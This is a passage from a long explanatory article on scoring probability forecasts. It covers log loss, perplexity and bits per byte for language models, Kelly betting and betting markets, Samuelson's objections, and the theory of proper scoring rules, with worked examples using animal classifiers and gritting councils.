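They also describe a consistency check. A forecaster's average ignorance should equal the average entropy of their forecasts, which is the ignorance they expected. Animal classifier A's five forecasts have an average entropy of 1.08 bits, close to its actual loss of 1.11. Classifier B's have an average entropy of 1.01 bits, but its loss was 1.77, which suggests overconfidence, although five photographs are weak evidence. Passing the check doesn't show skill, because a forecaster who only repeats long-run frequencies also passes.

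Roulston and Smith's example is the temperature at London's Heathrow airport over almost two years from February 1999. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, and they counted how many runs put the temperature above the average for the time of year. They added one fictitious run and split it equally between "above" and "below", so that when all 51 runs agree, the other side still gets a probability of about 0.01. Without a forecast, the ignorance is 1 bit. Forecasts up to three days ahead reduced it to about 0.63 bits, which raises the geometric mean score from 0.5 to 0.65. The advantage shrank at longer lead times and was gone by day nine.

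### Perplexity from speech recognition to language models

In 1977, Lalit Bahl, Frederick Jelinek, James Baker and Robert Mercer proposed perplexity as a measure of how difficult a speech recognition task is. Vocabulary size, the obvious measure, ignores how predictable the speech is. *Performance vs. Perplexity* lists the following tasks in a table of test results for speech recognisers.

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Words recognised wrongly |
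|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Resource Management (naval queries) | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel enquiries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Wall Street Journal | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Conversational speech | over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

The air travel task has fifty times the vocabulary of the spoken letters and digits but a third of the perplexity, because callers ask predictable things. Recognisers made half as many errors on it. But conversation has twice the error rate of newspaper text despite its lower perplexity, because perplexity doesn't measure how clearly people speak or how alike the words sound.

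The blog post *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* notes that ecologists measure species diversity with the same quantity as perplexity, the exponential of the entropy. It equals the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse.

Brown and colleagues at IBM used code length to find an upper limit on the entropy of English. They trained a model on 583 million words to predict each word from the previous two, and scored it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words from 500 documents printed in 1961. The cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.30 per character and a perplexity of 3.4. Because the divergence cannot be negative, the cross-entropy is an upper limit on the entropy whatever the true probabilities are. The standard Unix compression program needed 4.43 bits per character for the same text.

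They chose characters as the unit so that other researchers could compare results without agreeing on a vocabulary. They also warned that the model must know nothing about the test text. Even restricting the model to the characters that occur in that text would have lowered the figure noticeably and made it invalid as an upper bound.

### What perplexity can compare

Language models split text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and each model's tokenizer splits it differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, or 4 bits per token. Another splits the same text into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 32, or 5 bits per token. Both need 1,000 bits to encode the text, so both gave it the same probability, but the second model's perplexity is twice the first's.

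The usual remedy is to take the Nth root with N as the number of bytes instead of tokens. *zip2zip* (2025), which tests a method for adapting a model's vocabulary while it runs, reports this byte-level perplexity, and both models above would score 2. Other researchers report its logarithm, bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) computes it on 18,523 held-out documents. The notes for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project for training language models, recommend watching bits per byte on held-out text to check whether a code change has helped. Karpathy has since let an AI agent edit such training code overnight with the sole objective of lowering this number.

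*Objective vs. Search* (2026) argues that bits per byte is directly comparable across tokenizers because the byte count is a property of the text. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) disagree in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They scored untrained models, which give every token the same probability, and found that some tokenizers still got better bits-per-byte scores than others. On English web text, the best vocabulary had about 24,000 tokens. The scores differ because a tokenizer that stores common words as single tokens makes ordinary English more probable than gibberish even before training. If a tokenizer cuts text into blocks of equal length, the untrained model always scores 8 bits per byte.

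As a measure of code length, bits per byte should include the tokenizer's contribution, because the tokenizer helps to compress English. However, it compares complete systems, so it cannot show how much the network contributed. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have three desirable properties at once: only the true probabilities score best, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie.

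Bits per byte is not comparable across languages because, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out, the same content takes different numbers of bytes in different scripts. A Greek letter takes two bytes in UTF-8 and an English letter takes one, so if a sentence needs the same number of bits in both languages, the Greek version appears about twice as well predicted. Scores on different texts in the same language are also hard to compare, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the text itself. A model may score better on legal boilerplate than on poetry simply because boilerplate is more predictable.

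A low code length does not guarantee good answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers and had trained on the same documents. Across these models, the correlation between bits per byte and test results was 0.02 for grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematics, where a strong relationship would be close to −1. The tests were noisy and the models similar, which lowers any correlation, but the correlation is also weak because code length measures more than the choice of answer. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question by writing out an option, the code length of the right answer includes the bits needed to write one of the listed options rather than some other text, as well as the bits needed to choose the right one. For an untrained model on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, the first part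 was 95.5 bits and the second 40. Across 49 trained models, most of the difference between tokenizers lay in the first part, which has no effect on accuracy. To score a language model as a classifier, one should therefore divide the probability of each option by the total for all the options before taking the geometric mean.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a decisive error. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy strings of bits. They proved that if a common type of network confidently copies arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence, it copies other strings wrongly with almost the same perplexity. In their experiments, one string was all zeros and the other was zeros with a 1 at the end. An error that adds 10 bits to the code length of a 1,000-symbol string raises the average by only 0.01 bits per symbol.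 The error is still visible in the total length, because 10 extra bits make the whole correct copy about a thousand times less probable. Where one wrong symbol spoils the answer, the whole answer should count as one case.

Researchers can also look at single tokens instead of the average. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ in a few decisive words and checks whether the difference in perplexity comes from those words.

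### Why code length should matter to a forecaster

A hospital that forecasts recovery does not need short messages about which patients recovered. Roulston and Smith write that the code "merely provides a philosophical basis" for their score. If code length is a good measure of forecasts, the reason must be something other than saving bits.

One reply is that bits measure information even when nobody sends a message. In an example from the blog post *Information scoring*, a host draws one of twelve names from a hat, and the winner is one of three Canadian men in the draw. Before any hints, a guest gives this a probability of 0.25. She moves to 0.5 on hearing that the winner is a man, and to 1 on hearing that he is Canadian. Each hint doubles the probability she gives to the truth, so it is worth one bit. The example makes the unit intuitive, but it assumes that doubling is the right way to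 measure progress.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) derives the logarithm from a requirement that does not involve codes. It defines the value of a hint as the amount by which the hint reduces the best achievable expected loss. It requires that this value not rise when one merges outcomes that the hint does not help to tell apart. Suppose half of all photographs show cats, a quarter dogs and a quarter foxes, and the hint reveals only whether the animal is a cat. Merging dogs and foxes into one category must then not raise the hint's value.

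| Loss | Value of the hint with cat, dog and fox | Value with cat and "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| Brier score | 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

Under the Brier score, the same hint becomes more valuable when dogs and foxes share a label. Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, only the log loss satisfies the requirement, up to a change of units. With two outcomes, many other losses satisfy it, including the Brier score, so the argument does not justify choosing the log loss for forecasts of rain or recovery. The requirement also suits a measure of information better than a measure of usefulness, since a farmer with chickens may have good reason to value a hint differently when foxes have their own label.

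Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, deal with the two-outcome case and with users whose purposes are unknown. They consider every loss function that is smooth and convex and under which reporting the true probability is the only best policy. For each of these, they prove that the extra expected loss from using $q$ instead of the true $p$ is at most a constant times the divergence. For squared error the bound is

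$$(p - q)^2 \le D(p \,\|\, q)$$

with the divergence in natural units. The forecast of 0.9 for a probability of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.04 and a divergence of 0.154. A forecaster who gets the divergence close to zero is therefore safe under all these losses at once. The reverse does not hold. If an event has probability 0.01 and the forecast is 0.0001, the squared error is only 0.0001 but the divergence is 0.036, 370 times as large.

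This guarantee is about small divergences and does not rank imperfect forecasters. For the event with probability 0.95, the forecast of 0.85 had a smaller divergence than the forecast of 0.999 but a larger squared error. Painsky and Wornell also note a drawback of the guarantee, that the divergence can shrink more slowly than the other losses as the forecast improves.

Roulston and Smith relate ignorance to ordinary decisions as well as to betting, where it determines how fast a gambler's wealth grows. A council can pay a cost $C$ to grit the roads or risk a loss $L$ if they freeze, and it should grit when the forecast probability of frost is at least $C/L$. This ratio varies between councils, so a small change in the forecast from $f$ affects only those whose ratio is close to $f$. If the true probability is $p$, the change in the councils' average expected loss is proportional to $f - p$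 times the number of councils affected. The expected log loss changes at the rate $(f-p)/(f(1-f))$. The log loss therefore represents the average loss of a population in which the number of councils with ratio $a$ is proportional to $1/(a(1-a))$, leaving out ratios very close to 0 or 1. If all ratios are equally common, the average loss corresponds to the Brier score instead.

In the first population, users with a ratio of 0.01, for whom very small probabilities matter, are about 25 times as common as users with a ratio of one half. A council that can spend £1,000 on gritting to avoid a loss of £1 million should grit whenever the probability of frost is above 0.001. If the true probability is 0.01 but the forecast is 0.0001, the council does not grit and faces an expected loss of £10,000. A council that would have to spend £500,000 to avoid the same loss is right not to grit under either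 probability.

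## Betting and the growth of wealth

The link that Roulston and Smith draw between the log score and a gambler's wealth comes from John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wanted to give Shannon's theory a meaning in situations where nobody encodes anything. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmakers hear them.

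If the wire is always right and the bets pay even money, the gambler doubles his capital with every game by betting all of it. If the wire is right only 70% of the time, betting everything still maximizes his expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.4 per game. After ten games he expects 29 times what he started with, but he has a 97% chance of being broke, because a single wrong message ruins him. Kelly's gambler instead bets a fixed fraction of his capital, and here 40% gives the fastest long-run growth.

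### Staking wealth in proportion to forecasts

Keeping 60% of the money and betting 40% on the wire's team is equivalent to staking 70% on that team and 30% on the other, because at even money, 30% on each side returns the 60% whichever team wins. The best stakes therefore equal the true probabilities.

In general, let a forecaster spread all his wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to his probabilities. If $o_i$ is the amount paid per pound staked on the outcome that occurs in round $i$, including the stake itself, his wealth after N rounds is

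$$\frac{W_N}{W_0} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} o_i\, p_{i,\text{true}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \left(\frac{W_N}{W_0}\right)^{1/N} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} o_i\right)^{1/N} \times G$$

If a bettor divides all his wealth among the classes in proportion to the probabilities he assigns them, his average growth factor per round is the geometric mean of the odds on the true classes times his geometric mean score. The odds are the same for everyone, so among bettors who start with equal wealth, whoever has the higher score ends up richer.

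Suppose every class pays 3 for 1 on the five animal photographs, and classifiers A and B start with £100 each. After four photographs both have £1,750. On the fifth, the fox, A stakes 10% of its money on the right answer and B stakes 1%, so A ends with £525 and B with £52. B has lost about half of its original £100, although it picked the right animal in four of the five photographs.

The next table uses the earlier example in which 70% of the pictures show cats, with odds of 2 for 1 on both cat and dog. The last column assumes 100 rounds with exactly 70 cats.

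| Probability given to cat | Factor after a cat | Factor after a dog | Average factor | Growth factor per round | £100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | £100 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.063 | £43,200 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.086 | £375,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.931 | 8p |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | £0 |

The growth factor is 1.4^0.7 × 0.6^0.3 = 1.086 for the honest forecast of 0.7 and 1.8^0.7 × 0.2^0.3 = 0.931 for the forecast of 0.9. It peaks at the true probability, and any forecast above about 0.86 loses money in the long run even though it favours the likelier winner. The average factor, however, keeps rising with exaggeration, because a lucky run pays so much.

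The odds do not affect which forecast maximizes the expected logarithm of the growth factor. This expectation equals a term that depends on the odds but not on the forecast, minus the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. Kelly remarks that the gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

The odds determine whether the gambler makes a profit. Suppose he stakes a fraction $p$ of his wealth on each outcome, where $p$ is his probability for it, and the bookmaker pays $1/q$, where $q$ is the bookmaker's probability. Each round then multiplies the gambler's wealth by $p/q$ for the outcome that occurs. The gambler's log score minus the bookmaker's is therefore the logarithm of this factor, as MacKay (2025) notes in *Who has the best probabilities?* On average, this difference equals the bookmaker's divergence from the truth minus the gambler's.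 In the table, the bookmaker's probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.082 in natural units and the forecast of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.154, so a gambler who bets on that forecast loses in the long run.

Kelly proved that, with probability one, his gambler eventually gets and stays ahead of anyone who bets different fixed fractions. He left open whether a strategy that changes over time could do better. In 1961, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* showed that none could. The ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's converges to a finite limit, and that limit is zero if the rival's cumulative shortfall in expected growth increases without bound. Breiman also proved that no other strategy reaches a very large target in less time on average.

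### When the operator takes a cut

A racetrack keeps part of the money bet. If cat and dog each pay only 1.8 for 1, a gambler who bets all his wealth in proportion to his honest probabilities sees it shrink by a factor of 0.977 a round. Under Kelly's solution, he bets 32.5% of his wealth on cat, bets nothing on dog and holds back the rest, and his wealth grows by a factor of 1.045 a round.

Wealth then no longer tracks the geometric mean score. Two gamblers who give cat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.55 both refuse these odds and keep their money, whatever their log scores. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) avoids the problem by requiring the bettor to stake everything in every round.

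Many gamblers deliberately stake less than Kelly's fraction because people often overestimate their advantage and, as MacKay notes, growth falls off quickly if one bets too much. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that betting a share $\lambda$ of the Kelly fraction is the same as betting fully on the probability $\lambda p + (1-\lambda)m$, where $m$ is the market's probability. The forecaster who says 0.9 and bets half of Kelly's fraction against odds of 0.5 therefore bets as if he believed 0.7. His wealth grows by the full factor of 1.086 a round, but his geometric mean score is still 0.466.

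### Two forecasters betting against each other

Two forecasters can do without a bookmaker. Each spreads his wealth over the outcomes in proportion to his forecast, all the stakes go into one pool, and those who backed the right outcome share the pool in proportion to what they staked on it. This is parimutuel betting. If A and B hold $w_A$ and $w_B$, their stakes on the true outcome are $w_A p^A$ and $w_B p^B$, so the pool divides in that ratio. After N rounds

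$$\frac{W_A}{W_B} = \frac{w_A}{w_B} \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p^A_{i,\text{true}}}{p^B_{i,\text{true}}} = \frac{w_A}{w_B}\left(\frac{G_A}{G_B}\right)^N$$

The ratio of the two classifiers' wealth changes by a factor equal to the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole record, which is the Bayes factor. Suppose the animal classifiers start with £50 each. They agree on the first four photographs, so no money changes hands. On the fox, A has £5 on the right answer and B has 50p, so A receives £90.91 of the £100 pool and B receives £9.09. If the animal had been a dog, B would have gained only £3.

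Beygelzimer and colleagues obtained the same result for any number of Kelly bettors trading in a market. The market's probability is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth, and each bettor's share of the wealth changes exactly as Bayes' theorem would update the probability that he is right. Since no share can exceed 1, the market's total log loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that bettor's initial share. With 100 equally rich bettors, this limit is 4.6 over any number of rounds, so after 200 rounds the market's geometric mean score is at least 97.7% of the best bettor's.

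Betting can also score forecasts that change before the outcome is known, whereas averaging log scores treats repeated forecasts of one event as separate cases. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives the example of a basketball game that the home team wins. At the start of the four quarters, Bob gives the home team an 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Their average log losses are identical. But Alice moves to each new probability before Bob does, so if they start with $50 each and bet against each other throughout the game, Bob ends with $40.55.

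Beuoy tested the idea on simulated games in which the first side to reach 100 points wins, comparing a correct model of the chance of winning a point with an incorrect one. Over single games, the bankroll and the average log loss identified the correct model about equally well. When the bankrolls carried over for 50 games, the bankroll was more accurate than the log loss in 61 of 110 pairings of models, equally accurate in 47 and less accurate in two. When each case has one forecast, neither method has an advantage, because the product of the assigned probabilities determines both.

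### Scores made from betting pools

In 2004, Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed a rule that pays forecasters from a fixed fund according to their accuracy relative to their rivals, and that still makes honest reporting the best strategy. Johnstone's *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (2007) modifies this rule by treating the competitors as Kelly bettors in a closed tournament. With equal stakes, each forecaster's money is multiplied by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, divided by the group's average probability for that outcome. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of this factor.

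The modified rule is not proper, because a forecaster's own report moves the average and worsens his odds. If he believes the probability is 0.7 and his only rival reports 0.5, his best report is 0.64. With ten rivals who all report 0.5, it is 0.69. Johnstone shows that near-honest reporting is an equilibrium under realistic conditions, meaning that no competitor gains by abandoning it while the others keep to it.

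The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule removes this distortion by having a sponsor fund the payments. The sponsor posts a forecast, and anyone may replace it with another. When the outcome is known, each participant receives a fixed sum times the logarithm of his probability for that outcome divided by his predecessor's. If the sum is £100 and the sponsor's forecast for cat is 0.5, someone who raises it to 0.7 gains £33.65 if the picture shows a cat and loses £51.08 if it shows a dog. The intermediate forecasts cancel when the payments are added, so the sponsor's total loss here can't exceed £100 × ln 2, or £69.31, however many people take part. Because the payment is already logarithmic, a participant who trades once and wants the most money on average should report what he believes, even if his utility isn't logarithmic.

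In *Log-optimal economic evaluation of probability forecasts*, Johnstone (2012) later questioned whether a forecaster's own score is the right measure of their value to a bettor who can consult several forecasters. Johnstone instead values each forecast by what it adds to the best portfolio of bets. A classifier that copies another has the same geometric mean score but adds nothing to the portfolio. One that is right when the others are wrong can be worth more than its score suggests.

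### The objection that the logarithm is only a taste

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which measures how much a person values each level of wealth. Kelly's gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of his wealth, as would someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. On this view, the betting argument for the logarithm is circular because it assumes logarithmic utility from the start.

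Kelly wrote that the reason for the logarithm "has nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. Logarithms of growth factors add over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) develops this argument by showing that the expected change in log wealth is the growth rate that one gambler experiences over a long time when bets multiply wealth. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), people's choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. This is evidence about how people behave, and it doesn't settle whether someone with other preferences would be making a mistake.

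The economist Paul Samuelson, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, first published in 1971, accepts that the growth strategy is "virtually certain" to end with more wealth over a long sequence, but denies that this makes it the best strategy for any finite number of bets, however large. He gives the counterexample of a person whose utility is a power of wealth. When bets are independent, the expected power of final wealth is the product of the expected powers of the factors by which each bet multiplies wealth. The best fraction to bet is therefore the same for one round as for a thousand, and it differs from Kelly's. At 2 for 1 with a 70% chance of a cat, the best fractions are as follows.

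| Utility of wealth $W$ | Share of wealth bet on cat | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{W}$ | 69% | 1.016 |
| $\ln W$ | 40% | 1.086 |
| $-1/W$ | 21% | 1.064 |

After 100 rounds, the Kelly bettor has about a 95% chance of being richer than the square-root gambler. But the square-root gambler's expected utility is more than four times what Kelly's stakes would give him, because he puts such a high value on rare, enormous fortunes. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that the log maximizer would beat him "with odds that go to one" but still declined to adopt that strategy. At 89, he wrote in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that only people with logarithmic utility should maximize the geometric mean.

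In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory but defends the Kelly strategy as useful. He cites Harry Markowitz, who argued that if one portfolio's wealth eventually overtakes another's and stays ahead forever, it is fair to say that the first does better in the long run, though a person with a finite life may still prefer the second.

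That long run can take a long time to reach, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) argues for risky ventures. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulated sequences of 700 bets. Each bet has an expected profit of 14%, and each sequence starts with a wealth of 1,000.

| Strategy | Lowest final wealth | Median | Sequences ending above 500 | Sequences ending above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
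| Kelly | 18 | 17,269 | 916 | 166 |
| Half Kelly | 145 | 8,043 | 990 | 1 |

The unluckiest Kelly bettor lost 98% of his money after 700 favourable bets.

Samuelson's objection concerns how people choose their stakes. If everyone bets in proportion to their forecast probabilities, the person with the higher geometric mean score ends up with more money, whatever anyone's utility function. But the square-root gambler who believes the probability of cat is 0.7 bets as if it were 0.845, so his wealth would reflect his appetite for risk as well as his forecasts. Wealth can serve as a score for beliefs only if everyone is required to bet as someone with log utility would.

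### Classifiers that nobody bets on

Kelly described a case in which his criterion fails. A gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His profits then add instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. If cats pay 2 for 1 and come up 70% of the time, a gambler who assigns them a probability of 0.7 and one who assigns 0.9 make the same bet and earn an average of 40 cents a week.

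If a bettor instead stakes a new dollar on each photograph, spread in proportion to a classifier's forecast, the total return depends on the arithmetic mean of the assigned probabilities. At 3 for 1, a $5 total stake on the five photographs would return $8.70 using classifier A's forecasts and $8.43 using B's. The geometric mean measures betting success when the winnings from one case become the stake for the next, whereas the arithmetic mean measures it when every case has the same stake.

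The harm from most classifiers' mistakes adds up in this way. Suppose a spam filter deletes any message to which it gives a spam probability above 0.8, and 70% of a certain group of messages are spam. If it gives them all 0.9, it deletes all of them, including the 30% that are genuine. It would delete the same messages if it gave them 0.99. But a bettor who raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 at odds of 2 for 1 would reduce their growth factor from 0.931 to 0.499. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compare ways of combining two probabilities. They use the log score because it corresponds to long-run growth under Kelly betting, but they also measure the losses from yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, their rules give results from 0.55 to 0.86, and four of the rules lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half.

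A hypothetical wager can show how much two classifiers' scores differ, even when no money is at stake. Classifier A's geometric mean is 1.2 times that of the forecaster who always repeats the class frequencies, so if both started with equal sums in a betting pool, A would have 2.5 times as much money as the forecaster after five photographs. But if nothing compounds, the growth of wealth is no reason to choose the logarithm. That choice needs a different argument, such as a later calculation that multiplies the classifier's probabilities.

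## Which scores reward honest probabilities

People who score forecasts usually want forecasters to report what they believe, whether or not anyone bets on the results. Suppose a forecaster believes that the classes of a case have probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_K$ but is free to report any other probabilities $q_1, \ldots, q_K$. If class $k$ turns out to be the true one, he receives the score $S(q,k)$, so the average score he expects is

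$$\sum_k p_k\, S(q,k)$$

A score is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, $q = p$, whatever the forecaster believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

Properness alone is a weak requirement. A rule that gives every forecast a score of 1 is proper, as Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, because the forecaster gains nothing by lying. Classification accuracy is also proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster gets a point when the class he rated most probable is right. If he thinks a picture shows a cat with probability 0.8, he expects 0.8 points whether he reports 0.8, 0.51 or 1.

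### Testing the log score and the assigned probability

The log score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $q$ expects to score worse than by reporting $p$, and the expected loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\|q)$. This divergence is minus the log of the geometric mean of the ratios $q_k/p_k$, weighted by $p_k$. The geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean, which is at most 1, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. For the same reason, a code built from the wrong probabilities is longer on average.

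The assigned probability itself, without the logarithm, is an improper score, which is why Nelson's Decisiveness rewards exaggeration. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives it as an example. A forecaster who believes cat has a probability of 0.8 and reports $q$ has an expected score of $0.2 + 0.6q$, so he does best by reporting 1. The table compares the two scores with the Brier score, for which lower is better.

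| Report for cat (belief 0.8) | Expected assigned probability | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | −0.592 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.500 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.545 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | −0.929 | 0.392 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −∞ | 0.400 |

### From weather forecasts to a general theorem

The problem first arose with weather forecasts. W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia in 1905. The American critic E. B. Garriott objected that the complications "would confuse even the patient interpolator". In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score now named after him. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Writers on the subject usually credit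 him with showing that strictly proper scores exist, although Border finds his argument hard to follow.

Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952) suggests using a logarithmic payment to encourage accurate probability estimates and mentions its connection with information theory. Good called such payments fair fees. For two outcomes, the fee could be £100 times $\ln(2q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the consultant gave to what happened. A consultant who always says 0.5 earns nothing. One who believes an outcome has probability 0.8 and says so receives £47.00 if it happens and pays £91.63 if it doesn't, an average gain of £19.27. If he says 0.9 instead, his average gain drops to £14.83, and if he says 0.99, he loses £23.59 on average. Hanson's market scoring rule pays the same amounts to someone who replaces a sponsor's forecast of 0.5.

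John McCarthy, who later designed the programming language Lisp, clearly stated the modern idea of a proper score in a 1956 paper on the value of information. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had imagined paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed. The payments had to induce the weatherman to state his actual probabilities and to make the measurements his client would have wanted, given their cost to him. The solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business and making a fair side bet with him about the weather.

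Suppose the client is a council that can either grit its roads for £1,000 or risk losing £10,000 if they freeze. Selling the business to the weatherman means that he bears these costs, and the council grits whenever he reports a probability of frost of at least 0.1. If he believes the probability is 0.3 and says so, the council grits and he pays £1,000. If he says 0.05, the council does nothing and he expects to lose £3,000. He also has a reason to buy a better thermometer whenever it would save more than it costs. This score is proper, but not strictly proper because every report above 0.1 has the same result. *Theory and applications of proper scoring rules* notes that every statistical decision problem produces a proper score in this way.

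McCarthy also stated, without proof, which scores are strictly proper. In 1971, Leonard Savage developed the theory for finite sets of outcomes and used it as a foundation for subjective probability. In *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971), Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to generalize McCarthy's result, and Border credits them with the full proof. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report published in a journal in 2007, extended the theorem to general sets of outcomes.

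### Every proper score comes from a convex function

The theorem is easiest to see with two classes, cat and dog. Let $p$ be the forecaster's probability for cat. The expected score for reporting $q$ is $p\,S(q,\text{cat}) + (1-p)\,S(q,\text{dog})$, so each report gives a straight line in $p$. The best expected score at belief $p$ is the height of the highest line there, and these heights form a curve $G(p)$. Because $G$ is the maximum of a set of straight lines, it is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If the score is proper, the line for report $q$ reaches the curve at $p = q$. Since the line never rises above the curve, it must be a tangent there.

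Any convex curve $G$ also gives a proper score. If the forecaster reports $q$, the score is the height of the tangent at $q$, measured at $p = 1$ if the picture shows a cat and at $p = 0$ if it shows a dog. A forecaster who believes $p$ then expects a score equal to the height of that tangent at $p$. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so the expected score is at most $G(p)$, which the forecaster achieves by reporting $q = p$. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the score is strictly proper. For classification accuracy, the curve is V-shaped, with its lowest point at one half. Each arm is straight, so all reports on the same side of one half get the same score for a given picture.

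With more than two classes, the tangent line becomes a tangent plane:

$$S(q,k) = G(q) + \nabla G(q)\cdot(e_k - q)$$

Here $\nabla G(q)$ is the gradient of $G$ at $q$, and $e_k$ is the forecast that gives class $k$ a probability of 1. If $G$ has a corner at $q$, the slopes of any plane that touches $G$ there and never rises above it can replace the gradient. $G(p)$ is the expected score of a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports it. For the log score, $G(p)$ is the negative entropy of $p$.

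For the log score, the curve at a belief of 0.8 has height 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500 and slope ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The tangent there has height −0.500 + 0.2 × 1.386 = −0.223 at $p = 1$, which is ln 0.8, and height −0.500 − 0.8 × 1.386 = −1.609 at $p = 0$, which is ln 0.2.

*Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) lists the log score, the quadratic score and the spherical score, which comes from the psychologist Thornton Roby. In the table, $\lVert q\rVert$ is the length of the forecast vector, the square root of $\sum_j q_j^2$, and $\theta$ is the angle between the belief and report vectors.

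| Score | Convex function $G(q)$ | Score if class $k$ is true | Expected loss from reporting $q$ instead of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$ | $\ln q_k$ | $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$ |
| Quadratic | $\sum_j q_j^2$ | $2q_k - \sum_j q_j^2$ | $\sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$ |
| Spherical | $\lVert q\rVert$ | $q_k/\lVert q\rVert$ | $\lVert p\rVert(1 - \cos\theta)$ |

We get each score by differentiating its convex function. For the log score, the slopes are $\ln q_k + 1$. The 1s cancel because the probabilities sum to 1, and $\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$ also cancels, which leaves $\ln q_k$. For the quadratic score, the slopes are $2q_k$, so the formula gives $\sum_j q_j^2 + 2q_k - 2\sum_j q_j^2$.

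The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s, and equals 1 minus the quadratic score. With two classes, many authors count only one of the two squares, which halves the score. On the fifth photograph, classifier A gave cat 0.2, dog 0.7 and fox 0.1, and the animal was a fox. The forecast's log score is −2.303, its Brier score 1.34 and its spherical score 0.136.

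The quadratic and spherical scores both adjust the assigned probability to remove the gain from exaggeration. The quadratic score doubles the assigned probability and subtracts $\sum_j q_j^2$, which grows as the forecast concentrates on fewer classes. The spherical score divides the assigned probability by the square root of that sum. With two classes, a forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 1 expects a quadratic score of 0.6, compared with 0.68 for reporting 0.8.

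### When the geometric mean itself is the payoff

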